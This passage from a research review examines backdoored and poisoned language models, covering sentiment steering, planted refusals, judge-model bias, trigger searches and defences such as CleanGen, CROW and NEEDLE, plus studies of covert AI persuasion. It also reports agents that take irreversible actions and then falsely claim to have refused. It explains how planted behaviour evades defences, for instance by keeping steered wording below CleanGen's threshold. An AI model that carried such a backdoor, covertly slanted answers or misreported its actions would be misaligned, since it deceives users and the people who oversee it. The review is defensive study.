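Yan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 detects the bias. However, its instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as criteria, but not balance. The published samples, which cover six questions, also count against this conclusion. ChatGPT labelled five of the six negatively steered answers as negative, but GPT-4 gave the steered answers a higher average quality score (7.8) than the clean model's answers (7.5).

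These samples can't be typical, because the overall average fell, but they show that a fluent, relevant answer can be slanted without getting a lower quality score. The average probably fell mostly because of answers in which the slant interfered with the request, such as a hostile reply to someone who asked for Biden's achievements. If so, quality scores are a poor way to detect subtle steering.

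GPT-4 rated each answer against the user's original question. Having it rate the same answers again, with the instruction to be negative added to the question, could help separate the two explanations. If the ratings recovered, the answers were competent but did not suit what the user had asked. If they stayed low, the answers had other faults, such as factual errors.

### How far to trust a judge model

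Judge models agree fairly well with people about political stance, but the level of agreement varies with the material. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the median score of their three judge models with human ratings of 200 answers. The correlation was 0.85, and the judges and the raters placed 80.5% of answers on the same side. The human raters were members of the research team, and all the answers came from open-weight models.

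The judges often disagreed about the answers of three closed models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Any two judges chose the same category (for, neutral or against) for only 39.7% to 57.8% of these answers, compared with 70.2% to 78.1% for the open-weight models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not check the judges' ratings of the closed models' answers against human ratings, so their evidence is weakest for closed models, the kind most people use.

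*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.626, between three judges and three people who rated 100 answers on a seven-point scale. The test was deliberately hard because the sample came from the condition in which the judges agreed least. At that correlation, the judges' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings.

Human raters also disagree with each other, though sometimes less than they disagree with a model. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people labelled 150 news sentences as for, against or without a stance, and agreed on 86% of them. Labels from the small model phi-4 matched one person's on 73% of the sentences and the other's on 70%. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* leaves the comparison of its scores with human ratings to future work.

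Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. When Anthropic tested judges of political even-handedness, two Claude models agreed with GPT-5 on 92% and 94% of samples, while human graders reached only 85% agreement in a similar test. The models still differed over evasive answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of responses that GPT-5 rated as even-handed although one response only looked helpful and never engaged with the request. Some of the disagreement may arise because there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Anthropic admits in a quote in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

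Judges also have political leanings of their own. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment toward the person named. The name should make no difference, so they measured inconsistency as

$$
\mathrm{IC}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(Y_i),
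$$

where *m* is the number of sentences and *H*(*Y<sub>i</sub>*) is the entropy of the labels for sentence *i*. Entropy is zero if every name gets the same label and grows as the labels become more mixed. All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages tested. They rated sentences more positively when the name belonged to a politician of the left or centre, and more negatively for the right and especially the far right. Larger models had stronger biases.

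Some of the gap between 0% negative answers for Biden and 35.5% for Trump may therefore come from ChatGPT's labels rather than from Alpaca's answers. The rise from 0% to 44.5% for Biden is more reliable evidence, because ChatGPT scored answers about the same man both times. A constant bias in its labels would mostly cancel out, although it could still hide answers that are only slightly negative.

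Using several judges does not guarantee that a neutral text will score zero. *PoliticsBench* (2026) chose three judges from different parts of the political spectrum and gave them control texts. On its scale, where positive scores mean left-leaning, a left-leaning text averaged 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. The judges agreed closely with one another, but that does not show that the zero point was correct. However, there was only one balanced text, and it may itself have leaned slightly left.

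Newer judges may be less sensitive to names. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare answers about international conflicts, and hiding the countries' identities changed the judge's scores only slightly. A second judge from another developer produced consistent rankings of the models.

Hiding the name is still worth trying because it takes little effort. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the politicians with invented people of the same sex, age and country, the labels became more consistent and usually slightly more accurate. The retailer could likewise replace the coffee machine's brand name in the answers with an invented one before passing them to the judge, though a mention of a famous founder or a well-known recall might still identify the company.

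## Finding and removing the planted behaviour

Someone who suspects a backdoor can look for it in the training data, the finished model or the model's answers, and can try to train or edit it out. Not everyone has the access these methods need. Usually only the developer can check the training data, and a retailer that rents a model over the internet cannot inspect its weights. These defences also do little against refusals that an outsider provokes through a filter or a retrieved document, because in those cases the model has no backdoor to remove.

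### Checking the training data

Poisoned examples that use a stock apology are the easiest to find, because a developer can list every example in which a harmless request gets a refusal and read through them. Slanted answers are harder to find because they still answer the question.

Yan and colleagues tried to filter out poisoned examples by quality, because a poisoned answer no longer quite fits its question once the attacker has deleted the virtual prompt. They had ChatGPT rate every example in the poisoned Alpaca dataset and kept only the highly rated ones, using the threshold from AlpaGasus, an earlier project that trained a better Alpaca on less data. The filter removed about 82% of the 52,002 examples.

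Each dataset originally contained about 520 poisoned examples, or 1%. The counts in the last column are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Attack | Poisoned share after filtering | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, OpenAI | 0.03% | 3 |
| Negative, Joe Biden | 0.15% | 14 |
| Negative, abortion | 0.70% | 64 |
| Positive, OpenAI | 0.13% | 12 |
| Positive, abortion | 0.90% | 83 |
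| Positive, Joe Biden | 1.14% | 106 |

Yan and colleagues count the filter as successful against both attacks on OpenAI and the negative attack on Biden, and as less successful against the other three. It kept about 18% of the clean examples and 20% of the poisoned examples that praised Biden, so it did not recognize that poison at all. The number of these poisoned examples fell only because the filter discarded most of the dataset. A quality filter catches a slant only when the slant makes the answer worse, and an answer that favours a politician can still be a good one.

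Adding balanced examples on the same subject also weakens the attack. With 0.5% of the data poisoned against Biden, the trained model gave negative answers 44.5% of the time. Adding as many normal answers about him as poisoned ones cut this to 21.5%, and adding twice as many cut it to 13.0%. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer cannot do this for every subject an attacker might choose. Draganov and colleagues found in 2026 that steered sentiment survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

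### Inspecting the finished model

Defenders often can't inspect the training data, because the attacker has deleted the poisoned examples or the model came from somebody else. *ToxScreen*, published in July 2026, tests whether a defender can find a trigger from the weights alone. It contains about 800 poisoned models, built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their backdoors change the model's tone, change its attitude to a named person, make it label harmful requests as safe, or switch off its refusals. The benchmark does not include targeted refusal, which is the reverse of switching off refusals.

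The defender in *ToxScreen* has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data, the trigger or a clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the benchmark, explain in a blog post that the defender has to know the behaviour because ordinary models have many trigger-like responses, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt begins with a request for Spanish. A defender who didn't know which behaviour was unwanted would flag all of them.

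The simplest search in *ToxScreen* is a look-up:

1. The defender collects about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary.
2. The defender inserts each token into about 150 test prompts and counts how often the unwanted behaviour appears.
3. The defender ranks the tokens by that success rate.

This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

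Three searches that follow the model's gradients never found the planted trigger. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a short text and calculates which token substitutions would make the unwanted answer more likely, repeating this until the text produces that answer. Many texts can produce the same behaviour, and nothing in the search favours the planted one, so it kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks. The look-up tests every candidate separately, so it cannot skip a trigger that is on its list.

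The researchers added the trigger to the random tokens, so it was always on the list. They also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The gradient searches had neither advantage, so the comparison is unfair to them. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and a random sample of 24,000 would contain a given token only about 19% of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary, but a two-token trigger could be any of more than 16 billion phrases.

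A high success rate doesn't prove that a token is the trigger. In one poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens switched off refusals at least 53% of the time, and in a poisoned Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked only 345th. Triggers that cause refusals might be easier to find. The backdoored models in BackdoorLLM refused at most 3.5% of harmless prompts without the trigger, so a working trigger should stand out.

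To separate planted triggers from accidental ones, *ToxScreen* also looks at how the input and the weights interact. Let *B* be the strength of the model's internal signal for the behaviour, such as refusal, *θ* its weights and *x* the input. The measure is

$$
\sigma_1=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|,\qquad
\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x\text{ with candidate }c)}{\sigma_1(x\text{ alone})}.
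$$

A large *σ*<sub>1</sub> means that small changes in the input strongly alter how the signal depends on the weights. Planted triggers reduced *σ*<sub>1</sub> more than most accidental ones did, which gave them a low *ρ*. Discarding candidates with a high *ρ* removed most false alarms and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues report in the blog post that a search using this kind of measure recovered 42% of triggers, while gradient search recovered none.

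A trigger based on meaning is easier to find by accident. The researchers trained one Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor triggered by several ways of referring to Joe Biden. Phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time, although neither had been a trigger in training. A defender who tries roughly the right subject may therefore find the backdoor without knowing the exact trigger.

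The look-up can help against sentiment steering only where the attack has worked, and tone steering barely worked on two of the six models. Entity steering worked on all six, but it has no inserted word to look for. *ToxScreen* calls it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, invisible to anyone who does not already suspect the target. A defender who does suspect the target can skip the search and ask the model a few dozen questions about it. The retailer could do this for every brand it sells, but the developer of a general chatbot cannot test every person and company in the world.

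Ordinary ability tests also provided some evidence of poisoning. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points in poisoned models, while other scores hardly changed. *ToxScreen* recommends monitoring such scores, but it measured the shifts against clean controls, which the defender it assumes does not have.

Hughes and colleagues also warn that their backdoors are unrealistic. They planted the backdoors with cheap fine-tuning, which often damaged the models so visibly that nobody would have deployed them. A search method that fails on these models will probably fail on better-made backdoors, but one that succeeds may not do as well on others.

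### Repairing the model

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Further fine-tuning on clean examples may overwrite the planted behaviour. Pruning might delete the weights the backdoor depends on. Quantization might weaken the backdoor, although it can also activate refusal behaviour that was dormant in the full-precision model.

*CROW* (2024), by Min, Pham and colleagues, adds a further condition to fine-tuning. As a model processes a text, each layer revises the internal representation it receives from the layer before. In a clean model these revisions are mostly gradual, while a trigger tends to cause an abrupt change. CROW trains the model to avoid such changes:

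1. It takes a small set of clean examples.
2. It alters their internal representation at the input slightly, in the direction that makes the later layers disagree most. This imitates the disturbance that an unknown trigger might cause.
3. It trains the model to keep the revisions gradual despite the disturbance, while still giving the normal answers.

If *h<sub>l</sub>* is the disturbed representation after layer *l* of *L*, the training loss is

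$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(1-\cos(h_l,h_{l-1})\big).
$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, so the second term grows whenever the direction changes sharply. The weight *α* balances smoothness against ordinary performance. CROW needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

Pruning did poorly against sentiment steering in *ToxScreen*. Removing half of the attention heads or layer components cut the attack's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but scores on the MMLU knowledge test also fell, from 58% to about 44%. Removing 90% of the weights or components raised the measured success rate to between 61% and 81% and reduced MMLU scores to the level of guessing. *ToxScreen* interprets this as evidence that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger. But a model this damaged may no longer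 write coherent text, and the judge may have labelled broken answers as negative.

### Watching the model in use

Some defences act while the model is answering, without changing its weights. Yan and colleagues added a request for accurate, unbiased answers to each prompt. This had almost no effect on sentiment steering in Alpaca. In GPT-3.5 Turbo it reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

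Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, compare the model with a second one as it writes. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues behind BackdoorLLM.) A backdoored model gives the attacker's words a much higher probability than a model without that backdoor would. For each token *x<sub>t</sub>*, CleanGen calculates a suspicion score:

$$
s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.
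$$

*P* is the probability from the suspect model and *P*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability from the second, "reference" model. The suspect model generates four tokens, and the reference model checks them together. If a token scores 20 or more, CleanGen discards it and everything after it, replaces it with a token from the reference model, and resumes generating with the suspect model.

Suppose a customer's question about descaling contains the trigger, and the suspect model is about to apologize. It might give the first word of the apology a probability of 0.95, while the reference model, which treats the question as ordinary, gives it 0.01. The score is 95, so CleanGen replaces the word and prevents the apology.

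The reference model can be weaker than the suspect one, but it must split text into the same tokens. It may contain a backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it. On ordinary questions, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens and increased the time per token by about 30% on average.

On one of Yan and colleagues' steered models, CleanGen cut the success rate of sentiment steering from 35% to 2%, while the answers' quality score barely changed, from 5.08 to 5.11 out of 10. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate only to 26%. Pruning lowered it to 9%, but the quality score fell to 3.20. Later work, including *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, uses CleanGen as a standard test of how well a backdoor resists defences.

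The threshold can miss subtle steering. Since no probability exceeds 1, a score of 20 is possible only if the reference model gives the word a probability of 5% or less. An attacker who steers with words that any model might plausibly produce, such as "adequate" instead of "good", could stay below the threshold throughout.

A monitor can also inspect the model's internal activity. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* trained a detector on one kind of backdoor and applied it to others. On refusal backdoors, its score ranged from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.90 across six models. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random prompt with the trigger above one without it. Even a score near 0.9 is too low for routine monitoring. Such a detector might catch 80% of the triggers and wrongly flag 20% of ordinary requests.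 If 100 of a million requests contained the trigger, it would produce 80 correct alarms and about 200,000 false ones.

### How the defences did against planted refusals

Li and colleagues tested these defences on their five refusal backdoors in Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned on 100 clean Alpaca examples, pruned half the weights and quantized to 4 bits. They also tried raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The table shows the percentage of prompts with the trigger that still produced a refusal.

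| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | 4-bit quantization | Pruning | High temperature | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | 94.50 | 70.11 | 97.92 | 22.00 | 21.47 | 11.65 | 0.13 |
| Company phrase | 98.99 | 11.20 | 95.42 | 29.50 | 21.20 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Date phrase | 54.91 | 8.50 | 43.17 | 3.50 | 9.57 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| One of the three | 89.90 | 62.50 | 93.16 | 32.50 | 18.32 | 5.88 | 0.11 |
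| All three together | 82.16 | 37.66 | 77.84 | 48.50 | 19.68 | 3.21 | 0.12 |
| **Average** | **84.09** | **37.99** | **81.50** | **27.20** | **18.05** | **4.66** | **0.09** |

Quantization had almost no effect on the planted behaviour. Fine-tuning worked well against the company and date phrases but poorly against the made-up word. This may be because the phrases consist of ordinary words, whose effect on the model shifts during any training on ordinary text, while the made-up word never appears in that text.

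CROW and CleanGen did far better. Two of CROW's developers, Yige Li and Jun Sun, also built the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

CleanGen's figures have a different problem. The table labels them as percentages, but they may be fractions. Percentages this small would require thousands of test prompts, and Li and colleagues used 200. Fractions would fit that number, since 0.13 would be 26 refusals and 0.03 would be six. The *CleanGen* paper also reports success rates as fractions. If Li and colleagues copied the values without converting them, CleanGen's true average is about 8.6%, and CROW was the better defence. The published table doesn't show whether they did.

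Li and colleagues searched temperatures from 0 to 3.0 and chose 3.0 for the refusal test. A model calculates a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>* for each possible next token, and the temperature *T* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$
p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .
$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Suppose that at *T* = 1 one token has a probability of 99% and Llama 2's other 31,999 tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At *T* = 3, the favoured token falls below 0.5%, and the model would nearly always pick one of the others at random. Real scores are less evenly spread, and software can restrict the choice to a few likely tokens. Still, answers at this temperature could easily be nonsense that contains no apology.

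Li and colleagues report perplexity to show that defended models still write well. The perplexity values for high temperature and CleanGen are all identical to those without a defence, probably because they measure how well each model predicts an existing text, which depends on its weights and not on how it chooses its words. These values therefore do not show whether customers would get readable answers under either defence, and the 18.05% for high temperature may come from a model that had stopped making sense. Perplexity is more informative where a defence changes the weights. Pruning raised it from 7.66 to 11.93, while CROW left it unchanged.

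The other half of the defence table covers jailbreak backdoors and contains a clear mistake. Its five success rates without a defence, which average 96.14%, are the main table's figures for flipped sentiment labels, not for jailbreaks, which average 84.24%. CROW's success rate of 85.62% therefore looks like a drop of about 10 points when it is actually a slight rise. Li and colleagues write that some defences made jailbreaks more successful, which is true only against the correct baseline. The refusal baselines match the main table, so the mistake does not affect the refusal results. It does hide part of the contrast that Li and colleagues draw, since against the correct baseline only CleanGen clearly reduced jailbreaks, to 42.22%.

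They attribute the contrast to what the attacker wants the model to output. A planted refusal uses the same sentence every time, so a defence has one stable pattern to suppress, whereas every harmful answer is different. They add that a defence that works against planted refusals may not work against other backdoors.

### Are planted refusals easy to remove?

*Shared Latent Structures* (June 2026) concluded nearly the opposite, that refusal backdoors are harder to suppress than others, perhaps because they reuse the model's own refusal mechanism.

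The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. It compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same prompts and found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three kinds of backdoor. It then blocked these features while training models on poisoned data, to stop the backdoor from forming. Blocking them cut the success rates of many backdoors from 80–100% to near zero, but was less effective against refusal.

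In the paper's other experiments, refusal backdoors were less robust. Suppressing one of the five features in an already poisoned Qwen3-8B removed the planted refusals completely. Suppressing each of the others on its own reduced them by 68%, 44%, 30% and 0%. By this test, refusal was among the easiest backdoors to switch off. However, the paper counted only explicit refusals, so a model that replied with nonsense would also have passed.

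The two papers tested different methods, which explains part of the conflict but not all of it. CleanGen checks only the model's output, so it removes an apology if the reference model gives it a low probability, whether the apology came from new circuitry or from the model's normal refusal mechanism. Reuse of that mechanism is a problem mainly for methods that work inside the model. But CROW also works inside the model, and it cut the refusal rate to 4.66%.

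The choice of model probably matters too. Li and colleagues ran their defences only on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, while the June paper used Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, from October 2026, compared several defences on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, and most of them left targeted refusal near 100%. This suggests that a fixed apology is not easy to remove from every model.

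Differences in scoring could widen the gap. Li and colleagues define the attack's goal as a specific refusal response, so they may have counted a reworded apology as evidence that the planted behaviour was gone, whereas the June paper counts any explicit refusal as a successful attack.

The October paper also tested what a defender can do once the trigger is known. Training the model to answer normally when the trigger is present cut the refusal rate to 0.5%, but the repaired model gave more harmful answers. The paper's own method, NEEDLE, tries to avoid this side effect. It estimates a direction *b* in the model's internal activity that carries the backdoor, and four directions, the columns of *R*, that carry legitimate refusal. It then removes from *b* whatever it shares with *R* and edits each relevant weight matrix *W*:

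$$
u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,\qquad W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}} .
$$

After the edit, *b*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*′ = 0, so these weights no longer add anything along the backdoor direction. Their output along the refusal directions stays the same because *u* is perpendicular to every column of *R*. A further correction deals with changes that build up from layer to layer. NEEDLE cut the refusal rate to 6.5% on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen.

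Refusal backdoors therefore overlap with legitimate refusal, but other backdoors can too. In the October paper, removing the direction of a sentiment-steering backdoor without protecting the refusal directions made the model more harmful. Overlap alone thus cannot explain why planted refusals would be harder to remove than other backdoors. Because of the overlap, anyone who repairs the retailer's assistant should test it afterwards on harmful requests as well as on questions about the coffee machine.

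Li and colleagues' results support only the claim that CROW and CleanGen can suppress one fixed apology in one model from 2023. Testing both on the newer models' refusal backdoors, with a judge model labelling the answers and rating their quality, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

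## What the attacks do to usability and trust

Planted refusals and steered sentiment do serious harm only if four things are true together:

1. An attacker can plant the behaviour in a system that people use.
2. The trigger occurs in ordinary use.
3. Neither users nor operators notice.
4. The people affected lose something that matters to them.

Researchers have planted both behaviours in many models, but people who interfered with real systems mostly did it through the input. The string that stopped Claude, the forbidden text in malware and the prompts behind companies' summary buttons were all text the model read. According to xAI, an employee changed Grok's system prompt. None of these cases involved poisoned training data. That may be partly because a good backdoor is hard to find, but poisoning is the longest-lasting form of the attack and has the least evidence from outside the laboratory.

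A trigger that occurs often and goes unnoticed is also hard to find, especially for an attacker who wants refusals, because a customer who is refused knows that the question went unanswered.

### How people react to a refusal

People dislike refusals even more than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 questions with an AI system's responses. Some answers were correct and some deliberately wrong. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals. Participants could tell that the wrong answers were less accurate but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, a refusal without a reason scored about 1.2.

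Giving a reason for refusing raised that score to 1.91 when two of the 18 responses were refusals. With four refusals, the score rose only to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance. This helps an attacker who plants refusals with tailored excuses, because most users will rarely trigger them. But a customer who keeps asking about the same coffee machine would probably lose patience.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 responses to sensitive requests. Replies that sounded cooperative but left out the useful details drew less than half the negative reaction of flat refusals. The "soft failures" that attackers can provoke with a planted document are much like these replies, so they may cause fewer complaints than open refusals, as well as being harder to detect.

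In both studies the researchers supplied the questions, and participants lost nothing when they got no answer. Economists have used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study what people lose in real work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, became less likely to publish a software release for two business days, then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic loss of output among experienced developers, apart from a small one on routine tasks such as debugging. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) cautions that the ban was short and that some developers may have bypassed it.

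Many people now rely on language models far more than they did in 2023. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) had knowledge workers go without these tools for four days and found gaps in the way they worked. But those workers, like the Italian developers, knew that the tool was gone and could plan around it. A targeted refusal usually blocks only one subject, but nobody tells the user that it is blocked.

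### When a program receives the refusal

A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or ask someone else, but in automated work one refusal can end the job. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models as security agents in a set-up that stopped a run at the first refusal it detected. In 93 defensive runs, which investigated past break-ins, refusals affected five runs by Claude Fable 5, two by Claude Opus 4.8 and none by the three GPT-5.6 models.

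On exercises in breaking into systems, Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before taking any steps. Those runs cost $1.64 in total, compared with $42.47 for GPT-5.5, which solved 94.1% of the challenges. Ordinary safeguards caused these refusals, but an operator who watches only spending would also miss refusals planted by an attacker.

Agents can also refuse too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. If the agent handling the retailer's returns had this fault, it could refund a customer and then report that it could not process the request. Staff who trusted the report might pay the refund again.

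When a system chains several components, one component's refusal may not reach the user. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that the search results could not answer, and compared a tool that returned irrelevant passages with one that refused. Three agents declined to answer 83.7% of these questions when the tool refused, up from 24.4% when it returned irrelevant passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 together declined only 3.2%. Search-R1, an agent trained to search, declined less than 1% and gave wrong answers to 94%. If an attacker made the retailer's search component refuse, some customers might get a confident but made-up answer about the coffee machine.

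A single refusal has little effect on later tasks in the same session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed refusals in an agent's history and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. After one refusal, the share of ordinary tasks refused rose by at most 2.4 percentage points across seven models. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of ordinary tasks, up from zero, while Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 0.8%. The danger is mainly to agents that keep one long history and encounter the trigger repeatedly.

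Operators can also mistake an attack for an ordinary failure. In the user complaints that *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected, 4.5% of the reports were about agents that stopped before finishing, and 15.4% were about agents that kept running without making progress. An operator who has seen both many times has little reason to suspect an attack when another job goes unfinished.

### When switching models does not help

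Refusals are visible to users, who can complain or move to another model. This limits the harm when an attack makes a general chatbot refuse a popular subject, because thousands of people would notice within hours and most of them could use a competitor's chatbot instead.

It works less well for the retailer's customers, who cannot choose which model the shop uses. It fails almost completely if the trigger picks out a small group. Suppose the assistant refuses warranty questions written in Portuguese. Staff who test it in English will see nothing wrong, and the customers may assume the shop doesn't offer support in their language. If the trigger is one customer's name, no other customer will get the same refusals. The refusals are also too few to notice in the monthly totals, as in the earlier example of 100 triggered requests among a million. And if a program reads the output, as in an automated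 audit, there may be no user to complain.

The person most harmed by a refusal is often someone other than the user who sees it. A customer who can't get an answer about one company's coffee machine might buy another company's with little inconvenience. The first manufacturer then loses the sale and has no access to the conversation, the logs or the model.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest study to a field test of sentiment steering. This preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third also used the unmodified version, then had a single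 conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert effect is small enough that it could be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, chance could move the difference between two of them by roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's starting views. The true effect could be zero or about three times the estimate, and even the larger figure would be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

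Velez and colleagues conclude that most experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is convincing for politics, but for sentiment steering more broadly, it matters why the covert effect was so small. People may have rarely seen the hidden argument because they hardly ever discuss one economic policy with a chatbot, or they may have read it many times without being persuaded. If exposure was rare, the result is weak evidence about a shop's assistant, whose customers encounter the slant when they are deciding what to buy. The result is more reassuring for the shop too if people resisted the argument.

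### Experiments in which assistants changed minds

Chatbots trying to persuade people are very effective under laboratory conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. The chatbots moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did.

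The chatbot's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. People were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

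A steered answer about a coffee machine has room for only a few claims, so it should persuade less than a 15-minute debate, but short texts can still sway people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than a single written message did, so the message alone moved them by about 7 points.

Hidden bias has also influenced people within a single session. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their views shifted, though most had not noticed the assistant's opinion and believed it had not affected their argument. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) gave Republicans and Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral assistant without mentioning bias. Participants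 asked it about little-known political topics and used it while dividing a budget. The biased versions influenced their decisions.

A model's persuasiveness depends heavily on how strongly it leans. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were much more persuasive when explicitly instructed to argue for a side. Their natural lean had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Sentiment steering can produce a slant anywhere between these two, so an attacker who keeps it subtle to avoid notice may give up most of its effect.

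Unlike the eight-week field experiment, these experiments showed every participant the biased text and measured opinions straight afterwards, and both choices favour the attacker. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effects of covert arguments fade at a similar rate, some of the influence from the first weeks of the field experiment would have gone by the end.

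### From policies to products and people

Most of these experiments concern political views rather than targets such as a manufacturer's reputation, but some evidence comes from everyday subjects. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in arguing with it.

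Effects have been smaller for well-known people. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports on an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a chat of about six minutes moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100. That is less than a third of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues found for policies, though the studies differ too much for an exact comparison. Most voters had already heard a lot about the candidates, whereas an assistant's answer may be the first thing a customer reads about a small manufacturer or a local dentist. Little-known people and businesses are probably easier targets, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

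Timing also makes purchases more vulnerable than votes. A customer may buy a coffee machine minutes after asking about it, so it hardly matters if the effect wears off within a month. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity straight after a conversation. The chatbot raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

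However, points on an opinion scale can't simply be converted into lost sales. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. To measure lost sales, an experiment on products would have to record what people bought.

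Customers find out whether the advice was good, which gives them a defence that voters usually lack. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning problems with an assistant that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the wrong assistant 21% of the time and the right one 67%. Without that feedback, participants followed the wrong assistant 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

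Using a product protects buyers much better against false praise than against false criticism. Someone who buys a bad coffee machine on the assistant's advice will soon find out that it is bad, but someone the assistant talks out of buying a good one will buy something else and never learn that the advice was wrong.

### Small effects and large audiences

A shift too small for any one person to notice can still add up. If *N* people use the attacked system, a share *e* of them meet the trigger, and the attack changes the decision of a share *d* of those, then the number of changed decisions is

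$$
N\,e\,d .
$$

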